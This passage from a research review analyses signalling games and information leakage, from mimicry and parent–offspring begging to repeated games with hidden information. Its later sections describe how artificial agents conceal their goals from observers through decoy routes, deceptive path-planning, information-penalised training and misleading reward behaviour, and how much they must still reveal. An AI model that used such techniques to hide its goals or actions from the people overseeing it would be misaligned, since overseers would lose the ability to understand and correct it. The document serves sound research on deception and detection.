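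Experiments on predators measure the pressure more directly. Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, printed model insects that ranged from fly to wasp, including mimics more accurate than any living hoverfly. Wild great tits learned that dishes marked with a fly held a mealworm and dishes marked with a wasp were empty. After about ten days with the full range, they still opened dishes marked with a 75% wasp-like mimic before those marked with a wasp, but they avoided these mimics more than less accurate ones. These birds therefore still favored closer resemblance when a mimic was already 75% wasp-like.

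The pressure to conceal did fade for other predators. Mantises and crab spiders treated a half-wasp much like a wasp, whereas jumping spiders did so only when the insect was 75% wasp. Chicks responded more to colour and size than to shape and pattern, so selection may not remove differences in shape and pattern. The great tits also became less selective in a second experiment, in which most of the insects looked like wasps. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the task had become hard enough to reduce the birds' motivation.

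The great tits risked losing only a little time if they chose a wasp. Pike and Burman tested whether more harmful mistakes weaken the pressure to conceal in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics* (2023). Thirty people played a computer game in which they attacked or skipped patterns of blue and yellow pixels. Attacking a mimic earned a point, while attacking a model lost a point and brought either a mild electric shock or a harmless vibration. When players risked a shock, mimics could differ more from the models and still escape as often. This supports the idea that receivers ignore a leak when acting on it is risky enough.

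Receivers may also know too little. McLean and Herberstein (2021), in *Mimicry in motion and morphology*, tested four explanations on Australian ant mimics and found support only for limited information. Predators must decide while still learning, so they may never learn to recognize some poor mimics. Their experience also affects which differences matter. In *Birds select for higher mimetic accuracy* (Szabó, Váňová and colleagues, 2025), great tits that had learned to avoid both black and black-and-red ants also avoided a black-and-red spider with an inaccurate shape. Birds that had seen only black ants attacked it more often.

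The experiments show that pressure can fade before a mimic is perfect, but how close the mimic must get first depends on the predator's eyesight, experience and incentives. The mimics could not evolve in any of the experiments, so the results do not show whether mutation maintains the remaining differences.

### When concealment itself has a cost

*The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* gives a different reason why a leak can last. In its model, an attacked plant can hide cues from competing neighbours, but doing so lowers its own fitness. Hiding them benefits the plant when this loss is smaller than the neighbours' net benefit from the warning, which is the damage they avoid minus the fitness they lose by defending themselves.

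Neighbours in this model always respond to the cue, so the pressure to suppress it does not fade. Cues survive only where suppressing them would reduce fitness too much. A companion model of active warnings does let neighbours evolve to ignore a signal. In that model, false alarms can spread at first because they make competitors waste resources, but selection then favours neighbours that ignore them.

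In the fading-pressure model, the leak persists even without mutation if concealment also reduces fitness. Suppose staying silent reduces each sender's fitness by k, while leaking still reduces it by s·x. The leak then settles at x = k/s, because silent senders do better above that level and leakers do better below it. If k is 0.005 and s is 0.1, that level is 5%. If leaking instead reduces fitness by a constant s, the leak closes completely when s is greater than k and otherwise does not close at all.

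Even a small penalty for concealment can therefore make a slowly closing leak settle at a stable level. Better optimization would not remove the remaining leak, because at that level a leaker would gain nothing by going silent.

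## Can a partly honest signal be stable when interests conflict?

The robots at the food had nothing to gain from being found, so a light that attracted others could only hurt them. Other senders have mixed interests. A chick does better if its parent believes it is hungry, whether or not it is, so the truth helps it only when it is hungry. If a sender sometimes gains from the truth, its signal can stay partly honest at equilibrium, even without mutation to restore the honesty or a penalty for silence.

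### Free messages can be true but vague

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of free messages, or "cheap talk", in 1982. Suppose an adviser knows how much money a project needs, a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The adviser sends a message to a funder, who then chooses how much to give. The funder wants to give exactly what the project needs, while the adviser always wants the funder to give b more. Each loses the square of the difference between the amount given and the amount they want.

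The adviser cannot honestly report exact figures here, because if the funder believed them, the adviser would add b to each one. But if b is 0.1, the adviser can report honestly using two vague messages, "low" when the need is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The funder then pays the average need for the message received, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An adviser whose project needs exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is midway between the two payments. Anyone with a smaller need prefers the low payment and anyone with a larger need prefers the high one, so no adviser gains by sending the wrong message.

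With less bias, the adviser can divide the range more finely. As the bias grows, the messages become fewer and the ranges they cover more unequal, as *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, a tutorial on the model, describes. For this version of the model, the most informative equilibria are:

| Adviser's bias b | Number of distinct messages | Information about the need |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.55 bits |
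| 0.05 | 3 | 1.40 bits |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.88 bits |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.47 bits |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 |

There is also always an equilibrium in which the messages mean nothing and the funder ignores them, and this is the only equilibrium once the bias reaches 0.25.

People seem to roughly follow this pattern. In a laboratory experiment by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), senders could send free messages, burn money to make their messages more credible, or do both. They preferred free messages, which tended to break down only as interests diverged further. The model that best fitted the results assumed that people are averse to lying itself. Human players may therefore be more honest than the payoffs alone would make them, which matters for any experiment that uses people to test theories about animals or machines.

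### How bluffing and disbelief balance

In the adviser's game, every message is true. A hybrid equilibrium also includes false ones. The usual example is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith devised to study begging. A child is either needy or healthy. Its parent has some food and cannot tell which, but the child can signal at a small cost to itself. Here is one set of values:

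| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the child is needy | 0.25 |
| a | Fitness a needy child loses if it gets no food | 0.9 |
| b | Fitness a healthy child loses if it gets no food | 0.3 |
| d | Fitness the parent loses by giving up the food | 0.3 |
| c | Fitness the child loses by signalling | 0.05 |
| k | Relatedness of parent and child | 0.5 |

Because they share genes, each side's payoff is its own fitness plus k times the other's. Feeding a needy child is worth ka = 0.45 to the parent and costs 0.3, so the parent gains. Feeding a healthy child is worth only kb = 0.15, so the parent loses. The parent therefore wants to feed the child only if it is needy, which in general requires

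ka > d > kb

A needy child gains a − kd = 0.75 from being fed, after allowing for the parent's loss. A healthy child gains b − kd = 0.15. Both gains exceed the signal's cost of 0.05, so a healthy child would also signal to a parent that always responded. Complete honesty is therefore unstable when

b > kd + c

Suppose that at first only needy children signal. Parents do best to feed every child that signals, and healthy children then do best to signal too. Once they all do, the signal carries no information. Feeding a random child is worth k[pa + (1 − p)b] = 0.225 to a parent, less than the 0.3 it costs, so parents stop responding. This step requires

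d > k[pa + (1 − p)b]

Now signals bring no food, and children that signal whether or not they are needy lose more by signalling than children that signal only when needy. Bluffing becomes rarer, signals become more reliable, and parents again do better by responding.

Between these extremes is a mixture from which neither side gains by moving. Parents are indifferent when the probability q that a signalling child is needy satisfies k[qa + (1 − q)b] = d, which gives

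q = (d − kb) / [k(a − b)] = 0.15 / 0.30 = 50%

A third of healthy children must bluff to produce that probability. Of every 12 children, three are needy and signal, and three of the nine healthy ones also signal. Healthy children are indifferent between bluffing and staying silent when the expected gain from a bluff equals its cost, so r(b − kd) = c, where r is the probability that parents respond. This gives r = 0.05/0.15 = 1/3, so parents must respond to a third of all signals.

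A signal thus raises the probability of need from 25% to 50%, while silence lowers it to zero. The signal carries 0.31 bits of information about need, out of an initial uncertainty of 0.81 bits. The parents' actions carry only 0.04 bits, because parents ignore most signals. An observer who measured only how receivers behaved would greatly underestimate how much the signal reveals.

A needy child gains r(a − kd) − c = 0.20 by signalling, so it would do worse by staying silent. The leak therefore does not depend on weak selection or poor learning, and could remain even if both sides optimized perfectly.

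The two sides' mixtures depend on different things. In each row below, one value changes and the others stay as they were:

| Change | Healthy children that bluff | Signals that parents answer | Probability of need after a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Signal costs 0.01 | 33% | 7% | 50% |
| Signal costs 0.10 | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Giving costs the parent 0.4 | 7% | 50% | 83% |
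| 10% of children are needy | 11% | 33% | 50% |

When children lose less by signalling, parents respond less, until bluffing is again barely worthwhile, so children do not end up bluffing more. The signal becomes more reliable when parents lose more by giving up the food, because they then need stronger evidence before they respond.

### Does evolution lead to partial honesty?

An equilibrium matters little if populations rarely reach it, so Kane and Zollman tested how often they do. They drew 1,000 random sets of payoffs for which complete honesty is an equilibrium, started each game from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies, and applied the replicator equation to parents and children separately. In almost half of these games, very few starting points led to honesty. In a matching sample of games where signaling reduced fitness less, populations reached the hybrid equilibrium much more often.

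Kane and Zollman then gave each child two signals, one with a high enough cost to support complete honesty and one without. With the values above, these costs might be 0.20 and 0.05. Partial honesty was the likelier outcome in the vast majority of games. Complete honesty was likelier only when both signals had very low costs. Partial honesty is hard to reach when the signal's cost is close to zero. The formula for r suggests that this is because parents then answer so few signals that the equilibrium is close to one in which they answer none. Because the games used random payoffs rather than a sample of real families, these frequencies indicate how robust the result is, not how common partial honesty is in nature.

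The same equilibrium appears in Michael Spence's model of the job market, in which workers use education to signal ability. Wagner analysed a simplified version with two kinds of worker in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*. When education is too cheap to separate them, all the able workers and some of the less able ones get it, and employers treat it as meaningful only part of the time. More starting points led to this mixture, or to cycles around it, than to complete honesty, both under the replicator equation and when players switched directly to their best response.

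Under the replicator equation without mutation, the shares of bluffers and responsive parents cycle around the hybrid equilibrium indefinitely. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) reports that a small amount of mutation makes the population spiral in to a stable point nearby. Without mutation, a leak that lasts only because the pressure to conceal has faded will slowly close, while a leak at a hybrid equilibrium continues and fluctuates in size.

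This difference could help to identify a hybrid equilibrium. *Between cheap and costly signals* (Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger, 2013) suggests telling partial honesty from honest costly signalling by looking for variation on both sides, with some senders bluffing and some receivers ignoring the signal. But the robots also varied on both sides, and they were not at a hybrid equilibrium. A stronger test would be to remove the bluffers and see whether bluffing returns quickly. At a hybrid equilibrium it would, because receivers would respond more to the signal and bluffing would become very advantageous. If the variation existed only because selection was weak, bluffing would return only through mutation or chance.

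Rubin and colleagues tested the prediction on people in *Communication without common interest* (2020). In one condition, the players' interests conflicted and signalling cost too little to align them. In the other, their interests already agreed. Partly informative communication developed despite the conflict, as the theory predicts, but the experiment is weaker evidence about why. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, point out that it did not separate the effects of the signal's cost and other incentives, and that a dislike of lying could also have made some players more honest.

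### Must an honest signal be expensive?

For decades, the leading explanation of honesty between rivals was the biologist Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, which holds that signals are reliable because they are wasteful. A peacock's tail, for example, would be a trustworthy sign of quality because only a strong male could carry it.

The Sidney game shows why this fails as a general rule. A healthy child stops bluffing if a bluff costs it at least 0.15. The needy child's cost doesn't matter, provided signalling is still worthwhile. If signalling cost needy children nothing and healthy children 0.15 or more, every signal sent could be honest and cost-free. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a wide class of models with continuous signals. An honest signal at equilibrium can have any cost, including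 a negative one, which means that sending it benefits the sender however the receiver responds.

The experiment by Számadó, Samu and Takács supports this. They had 196 students in Budapest play a game in which senders of high or low quality tried to win a resource worth 1,200 forints. Receivers wanted to give it only to high-quality senders. In some treatments, choosing the stronger of two signals cost low-quality senders an extra 1,500 forints, more than the prize, but cost high-quality senders only an extra 200. These cost differences affected the reliability of the signals much more than the amount honest senders paid did. Communication was very honest even when high-quality senders earned money by sending the stronger signal.

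According to Scientific American, Bergstrom and colleagues argued in 1997 that stable honesty can be so costly that both sides would be better off if the signal had never evolved. Whether this happens depends on the payoffs. In the Sidney example, the lowest cost that keeps every child honest is 0.15, and at that cost both parent and child do better than they would without a signal. The parent does worse only if the cost is above 0.3.

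Partly honest signalling reduces fitness less than fully honest signalling does, but in this example only the child benefits, gaining 0.05 on average over both states. Parents do no better by responding than by ignoring every signal, and they lose 0.0125 because signalling reduces their children's fitness. A partly honest signal can therefore be stable and informative while giving the receiver no net benefit. An outside observer who wanted to know which children were needy, and lost nothing by checking, might still find the signal useful, because they could ignore the silent half and check only the children that signalled.

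### Silence can be stable too

The Sidney game always has an equilibrium without communication. If no parent responds to signals, a needy child that signals loses 0.05 and gains nothing. If no child signals, parents have no reason to start responding. Wagner's job-market model also always has such an equilibrium, and the reinforcement learners in *Maynard Smith revisited* mostly learned to give the resource without any signal. Partly honest signalling can therefore persist where a hybrid equilibrium exists, but it may never arise.

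Some simulations found no lasting communication when interests conflicted. In the main game of *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication* (Noble, 1999), a sender knew whether a hidden state was high or low and could signal to a receiver, who could respond. Signalling reduced the sender's payoff by 1, and responding reduced the receiver's by 1. If the state was high, a response also changed each player's payoff by an amount that Noble varied from −5 to 5 for each side. He ran populations of 100 for 500 generations, 25 times for each of the 121 combinations. Communication was stable only where both sides gained from it. When a response gave the sender 5 and the receiver nothing, so that the receiver lost by responding, communication appeared from time to time and then collapsed.

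These results do not contradict the hybrid equilibrium, because they involve a different kind of conflict. In Noble's main game, the receiver's response did not affect the sender when the state was low, so the sender had no reason to bluff. Their interests conflicted when the state was high. Either the receiver lost by responding and learned not to, or the sender lost by informing the receiver and stayed silent. The second case resembles the robots at the food, except that Noble's senders had no bodies whose position could reveal anything.

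Noble also tried a variant closer to the Sidney game, in which senders wanted a response in both states, and communication almost completely broke down. But in this variant a response was worth the same to a sender in either state. Any response rate that made bluffing barely worthwhile did the same for honest signalling, so nothing kept honest signals more common than bluffs. In the Sidney example, food is worth five times as much to a needy child as to a healthy one, so a response rate that leaves the healthy child indifferent still gives the needy child a clear reason to signal. Communication largely recovered in Noble's variant when sending a signal reduced a sender's payoff five times as much in the low state as in the high state.

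Two other changes let communication survive when responding harmed the receivers. In one, receivers had a separate reason to stay responsive, such as using the same senses to find food. In the other, receivers mutated ten times more slowly than senders. Both changes helped senders exploit receivers, but they would not by themselves make a sender reveal something it would do better to hide.

Signals can be informative most of the time even when every equilibrium is uninformative. Huttegger and colleagues describe a game with free signals in which the sender always wants the receiver to choose "high", while the receiver wants to match the true state, which is high 40% of the time. At every equilibrium, the signals are meaningless and the receiver always chooses "low". Yet a small population with strong selection and very rare mutation spent 57% of its time signalling perfectly and only 19%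 at equilibrium.

In a small population, where chance matters, a change that greatly improves payoffs spreads more readily than one that improves them slightly. Moving from meaningless signals to honest ones raises the sender's average payoff from 0.48 to 0.88 and the receiver's from 0.6 to 1, while exploiting trusting receivers raises the sender's only from 0.88 to 1. The time spent signalling falls as the population grows, so this kind of honesty is unlikely to last in a large population.

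### When interests are completely opposed

In the examples so far, sender and receiver have shared some interest, as when parent and child both want a needy child fed. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez looked for informative equilibria at lower and lower levels of common interest. They generated random games with three states, three free signals and three possible acts, 1,500 for each level. The proportion of games with an informative equilibrium rose steadily with common interest, but a few had one even when sender and receiver ranked the acts in opposite orders in every state.

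They give a simple example. The first number in each cell is the sender's payoff and the second is the receiver's:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

At the informative equilibrium, the sender uses signal A in state 1, signal B in state 3, and each signal half the time in state 2. The receiver answers A with act 1. It answers B with act 2 in two-thirds of cases and with act 3 in the rest.

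After signal A, the receiver knows that state 1 is likely, and in state 1 act 3 would give it 6 instead of the 5 it gets from act 1. But in state 2, act 3 would give it 0 instead of 4. Act 1 averages 4.67 and act 3 only 4, so the receiver chooses act 1. The sender protects itself from exploitation in state 1 by sometimes using A in state 2. The receiver's acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58.

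The sender and receiver rank the acts in opposite orders, but in state 1 a good compromise pays them 5 each. The equilibrium is also fragile because, after signal B, all three acts pay the receiver the same on average. The receiver could therefore switch to choosing act 1 every time without loss, and the signals would then have no effect. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez found other cases that were harder to disrupt, but they do not claim that any exist in games where the two payoffs always add up to the same total.

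In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other loses. The sender can always choose signals at random, which leaves the receiver with only what it could get by guessing. At equilibrium, the receiver therefore cannot gain anything from the signals.

Populations need not be at equilibrium, though. Huttegger and colleagues report Wagner's result for senders and receivers whose interests are completely opposed. Under the replicator equation, the two populations never settle, and the amount of information in their signals varies over time.

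For example, suppose there are two equally likely states, and the receiver wins if it guesses the state correctly, while the sender wins if the receiver guesses wrong. If signal A happens to be more common in state 1, receivers evolve to guess state 1 when they see it. Senders then do better by using A in state 2, so A gradually comes to indicate state 2. Receivers evolve to guess state 2 instead, and the cycle repeats. The signal carries information at almost every moment, even though senders are always under pressure to mislead.

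Receivers that adapt in this way gain nothing over the long run, because senders change a signal's meaning each time receivers learn it. An observer that averaged over many cycles would find no connection between signal and state, but one that tracked the current meaning faster than senders could change it would do better than guessing. Mutation should eventually remove that advantage. It would draw the cycles in towards their centre, as in the Sidney game, but in a zero-sum game the signals at the centre carry no information.

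## Can an agent act on private knowledge without showing it?

In a zero-sum game, a sender loses nothing by choosing its messages at random if they have no direct effect on its payoff. But an agent's actions directly affect its own success. A robot that switches off its light but still joins the others gathered at the food helps to show where the food is.

If an agent acts on its knowledge of a hidden state, its actions vary with the state and so carry information about it. To reveal nothing, it must behave the same way in every state, which means not using what it knows. Even if the agent stays silent, its knowledge stays hidden only if the observer cannot see the actions that depend on it.

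Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, work out how much an agent's success must reveal about its goal. They have in mind a person whom an AI system assists, but the mathematics applies to any agent. Suppose there are N equally likely goals, only one of which can come about, and the agent achieves its own with probability P. An observer who sees everything that happens can guess that the agent wanted whatever it achieved, and will be right with probability P. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, guessing that well requires at least

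log N − h(P) − (1 − P) log(N − 1)

bits of information, where h(P) is the entropy of an event with probability P. For four goals, the minimum is:

| How often the agent achieves its goal | Least information revealed |
|---|---|
| 25% (chance) | 0 bits |
| 50% | 0.21 bits |
| 75% | 0.79 bits |
| 90% | 1.37 bits |
| 100% | 2 bits |

This minimum covers the whole course of events, including the outcome, so an agent may still reveal nothing until the last moment. It also assumes that the goals exclude one another. No observer can distinguish two goals that call for the same behaviour. An employee who works hard for the money and one who works hard out of interest may be impossible to tell apart until the pay stops.

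### A game in which partial concealment pays

In the 1960s, the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied how a player should use a secret when an opponent is watching every move. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, presents one of their examples. A fair coin toss selects state 1 or state 2 for the whole game, and only the informed player sees the result. In every round, the informed player picks a row while the opponent picks a column, and the opponent then owes the informed player the amount shown:

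| | State 1: left | State 1: middle | State 1: right | State 2: left | State 2: middle | State 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Both players see which row and column came up, but the opponent doesn't see the amounts. The game goes on indefinitely, and each player cares about the average amount per round.

Suppose the informed player hides everything by choosing rows without regard to the state. The opponent then loses 2 on average by picking left or middle, but by picking right loses 2 half the time and gains 2 the other half. The opponent therefore always picks right, and the informed player earns 0 on average.

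The informed player could instead use its knowledge fully by playing top in state 1 and bottom in state 2. This earns 2 whenever the opponent picks the right-hand column. But its first move reveals the state, and from then on the opponent picks middle in state 1 and left in state 2, so the informed player again earns 0.

It does better by revealing a little. In state 1, it picks top with probability 3/4 and bottom with probability 1/4. In state 2, it reverses these probabilities. It then plays the chosen row for the rest of the game. An opponent that sees top now believes that state 1 has a probability of 75%, and its columns cost, on average:

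- Left: 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3
- Middle: 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 1
- Right: 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1

The opponent loses at least 1. If it sees the informed player choose bottom, its belief in state 1 falls to 25%, and by symmetry it again loses at least 1. The informed player therefore gains 1 per round, although it has revealed 0.19 of the 1 bit it knows.

The opponent would also lose 1 if it ignored the rows and always picked right. Watching still protects it, because if the informed player knew the opponent wasn't watching, it could use its secret fully and gain 2.

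### Why the informed player cannot earn more

Let u(p) be what the informed player can earn per round if the opponent believes in state 1 with probability p and learns nothing more. In this game, u is:

| Belief in state 1 | 0% | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The informed player can move the opponent's belief, but the possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the starting belief. If the belief starts at 50%, for example, the player can move it to 25% or 75% with equal probability, and u peaks at both values.

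Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of any such game is the best average of u that the informed player can reach by splitting the opponent's belief. The informed player cannot do better because a rational observer's beliefs settle down. Renault's bound implies that, over T rounds, the belief in state 1 moves by an average of at most 1/(2√T) per round, or half a percentage point per round when T is 10,000. Once the belief has almost stopped moving, the informed player's choices hardly depend on the state, so it can earn little more than u.

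Longer observation therefore doesn't necessarily help the opponent. In the example, the informed player plays its first row in every round, so the opponent learns no more from a million rounds than from one.

A perfect optimizer would leave this leak open, because closing it would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0. The leak is part of an equilibrium, and the optimizer can't use the secret without it.

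### Games in which hiding everything is best

In other games, the informed player should reveal nothing. Suppose the informed player scores 1 for top and left in state 1, 1 for bottom and right in state 2, and 0 otherwise. If it acts on its knowledge, it scores 1/2 on average in the first round. The opponent then knows the state and avoids the column where the informed player could score, so the informed player scores nothing afterwards. If it instead picks top or bottom at random in every round, it scores an average of 1/4 per round.

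Here u(p) is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%, so any movement of the opponent's belief lowers the average value of u. The informed player therefore reveals nothing, but earns only what it would have earned without knowing the state. If both players know which round is last, the informed player can do better by hiding its knowledge until that round and using it then, when it has no later earnings to protect.

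In a third game, the informed player loses 1 if it picks the wrong row and the opponent picks the matching column. The right row is always safe, so the informed player has no reason to hide what it knows.

| Game | Earnings if it hides everything | Earnings if it reveals everything | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three columns | 0 | 0 | 1, by revealing part |
| Payoffs of 1 and 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4, by hiding everything |
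| Payoffs of −1 and 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 0, by revealing everything |

A conflict of interest therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will reveal its private knowledge, even between perfect players. The result depends on how much the agent can gain by using that knowledge and how much it loses when the opponent responds.

The examples also assume that the secret never changes. Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan (2019), in *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, let the state switch at random during play. The opponent's information then goes out of date, so its belief drifts back towards the long-run average. When the belief reaches a range where hiding gives the informed player a low payoff, that player reveals something again. In such games, the informed player can alternate between revealing and hiding for as long as play continues, so an observer keeps learning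 throughout.

### How much delay buys how much secrecy

An agent can hide its destination by taking detours. *Delay-Predictability Tradeoffs in Reaching a Secret Goal* (Tsitsiklis and Xu, 2017) calculates how much time this takes. In the model, an agent moves step by step through a network towards a randomly chosen location. An adversary sees every step and knows the agent's strategy, but not the goal or the agent's random choices. The adversary may guess once, and wins if it names the goal by the time the agent arrives.

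Suppose first that the agent can go directly from any location to any other. It can pick 19 decoys at random, then visit the decoys and the goal in random order. Even an adversary that knows all 20 locations has a 1 in 20 chance of guessing which one is the goal, and the agent reaches its goal after about ten steps on average.

For any connected network, let d be the greatest distance between two locations and w the average number of steps that the agent allows itself. If all locations are equally likely goals, then for w greater than d and no greater than the number of locations, the adversary's chance of winning against the agent's best strategy lies between

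1/(2w + 1) and 2/(w − d)

With 1,000 locations, a maximum distance of 10 and an average of 100 steps, the adversary's chance of success is between 0.5% and 2.2%, compared with 0.1% for a blind guess. If the agent takes twice as long, the adversary's chance falls by about half.

The lower bound comes from a strategy available to the adversary. An agent that needs w steps on average cannot spread its arrival evenly over an unlimited number of steps, so at some step it arrives with probability at least 1/(2w + 1). The adversary waits for that step and names the agent's current location, without needing to interpret the route.

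With enough time, the agent can hide its goal completely until it stops there. It can walk a fixed route through every location, if the network has one, and stop at its goal. Its steps up to that point are the same whatever the goal is. In a network of 1,000 locations, this takes about 500 steps on average.

Erturk and Xu (2019), in *Anonymous Stochastic Routing*, found that random disturbances to an agent's route make secrecy harder. In their model, some of the agent's moves fail and take it to a random neighbouring location, and the adversary sees the whole route, which may continue past the goal. If the agent plans a route with decoys and returns to it after every disturbance, it loses time, and the adversary can disregard the accidental steps. The better strategies make accidental and deliberate steps indistinguishable. In a network where every location connects to every other, the remaining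 penalty shrinks as the agent allows itself more time, but it never disappears.

### When the route gives the destination away

When an agent can't take long detours, it matters how close it can get to its destination before an observer recognizes where it is going. Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), define the "last deceptive point" as the last place on a route where some other destination still looks at least as likely as the real one. They assume an observer who judges the most likely destination to be the one the agent has come closer to by the greatest distance since the start.

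Let a be the distance from the start to the real destination, b the distance from the start to a decoy, and c the distance between the two destinations. The two look equally likely on the way between them at a distance from the real destination of

(c + a − b)/2

Once the agent is closer to the real destination than this distance, every route makes that destination look more likely than the decoy. If there are several decoys, each has its own distance, and the smallest applies.

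Suppose that a is 100 and c is 60. If the decoy is also 100 from the start, the agent must reveal its destination with 30 still to go. If the decoy lies on the way to the real destination, 40 from the start, the agent reveals its destination as soon as it passes the decoy, with 60 still to go. But if the real destination lies on the way to the decoy, which is then 160 from the start, the agent can stay ambiguous until it arrives. How much an agent must reveal therefore depends on what else it could plausibly be doing.

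Masters and Sardina compared several ways of planning routes on 50 problems from video-game maps, each with three decoys. They checked routes at six places before the unavoidable final stretch:

| Route | Average length | Still deceptive at 10% of the way | Still deceptive at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 215.9 | 78% | 12% |
| Straight to a decoy, then to the goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Shortest that avoids revealing places | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

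The last kind of route was only 15% longer than the shortest one and misled the observer at every check. Such a short detour was enough partly because the observer didn't account for deception. A person who saw the agent reach a decoy and keep going would rule out that destination at once, but the software observer was misled for longer. An observer that knew the agent's strategy, like the adversary of Tsitsiklis and Xu, could learn more from the same route.

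### Training an agent to hide its goal

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, were early to build concealment into an agent's training. Their agent, Alice, knew which of two goals paid a reward. A second agent, Bob, had to work it out by watching Alice. Alice learned to maximize

expected reward + β × I(A; G | S)

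where I(A; G | S) is the mutual information between Alice's action A and the goal G, given its position S. If β is positive, training rewards Alice for showing the goal. If it is negative, training penalizes Alice for showing it. To estimate the information, the researchers compared Alice's action probabilities for the current goal with the average over both goals. Alice needed neither a model of Bob nor any practice against it.

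The first test used a five-by-five grid. One of the top corners was worth 1 and the other −1, and each agent started at a random square. With β at 0.025, Alice moved towards the correct side immediately. With β at −0.025, it went straight up for as long as it could before turning. This hid the goal for longer without adding any steps, because the upward and sideways moves in a shortest route can be made in any order.

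The researchers then froze Alice's behaviour and trained Bob to use what it saw. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when Alice shared it, and the share of races Alice won rose by a similar margin. An Alice trained with β at zero mixed the two styles, and Bob did almost as well against it as against the Alice that shared. These results come from five Alices of each kind, each paired with the best of ten Bobs.

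On the grid, Alice could hide its goal without taking a longer route, so the researchers also designed a game in which hiding lengthened the route. Each goal became a door that needed its own key. Alice could also fetch a master key that opened both doors, but it was further away. With β at zero or 0.25, Alice took the direct route, and Bob beat or tied Alice in almost every game. With β at −0.25, Alice learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs. A Bob trained against one of these Alices beat or tied its opponent much less than half the time.

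### How much information remained

Strouse and colleagues mapped the information square by square and did not report a total, but the total for a single route can be calculated. From the middle of the bottom row, either goal is six moves away, four up and two sideways. The Alice that hides its goal makes the same first four moves for both goals, and its fifth move reveals which one it has. Because the two goals are equally likely, that move gives an observer the full 1 bit. The Alice that shares its goal reveals the same bit on its first move.

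The penalty, by contrast, adds up the information in every move, even if an earlier move has already revealed the goal. On this route, the Alice that shares reveals 1 bit in each of six moves, and the Alice that hides does so in only two. The penalized quantity falls by two-thirds, but an observer who watches the whole route still learns just as much. Training instead reduced the time Bob had to use the information.

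A stronger penalty could remove the remaining leak, but Alice would then have to act the same way for both goals. Its average reward could be no higher than zero, because any route to the correct corner for one goal would lead to the wrong corner for the other. The agent therefore cannot close this leak without giving up its task. Weak pressure does not explain the leak, since β stayed the same throughout training however little Alice revealed.

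The researchers also tried penalizing the information in Alice's position instead of in Alice's actions, with similar results. This measure suits an observer that sees only where Alice is, but it is calculated for each position separately. An agent that circled a block clockwise for one goal and anticlockwise for the other could visit every square equally often either way. It would then score zero, even though anyone who followed its movements would know the goal.

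### What later work has added

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested two other ways to hide a destination. One agent chose moves that made progress while keeping the observer as uncertain as possible. Another mixed useful moves with irrational ones. Both agents' goals were harder to identify than an honest agent's, but in every setting the real goal became clearer as the observer saw more of the route. With the most irrational agent, the observer rated the real goal and the likeliest decoy about equally probable on average, but some of that agent's routes were more than four times as long as the shortest one.

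They also asked 69 people to guess the destination from part of a route. After seeing a quarter of the route, people guessed little better than chance. The participants knew the agent might be deceiving them, and early on they tended to favour a false destination even when the agent was honest. Suspicion can therefore make an observer worse at reading a real leak.

An agent that randomises its behaviour can still reveal its preferences over time. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, examined a method that makes an agent's behaviour as random as possible while keeping its average reward above a set minimum. They proved that an observer with enough data can still recover the order in which the agent ranks all possible ways of behaving, as long as the minimum is higher than the reward for acting completely at random.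 This is possible because the method weakens the agent's preferences without changing their order. For example, if an agent chooses the better of two options 52% of the time, a few dozen choices reveal almost nothing, but after about 2,500 the difference from 50% is two standard errors.

Chirra and colleagues propose misleading the observer instead. Their agent gets extra reward for avoiding the best routes, subject to the same kind of minimum, so that an observer infers the wrong preferences. In their tests, this protected the real preferences better than randomness did, even against two observers designed to account for deception. But consistently misleading behaviour, like consistent lying, still informs an observer who has learned the pattern. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that systematically swapping an agent's outcomes, so that each goal leads to the wrong result, leaves the mutual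 information between goal and behaviour unchanged.

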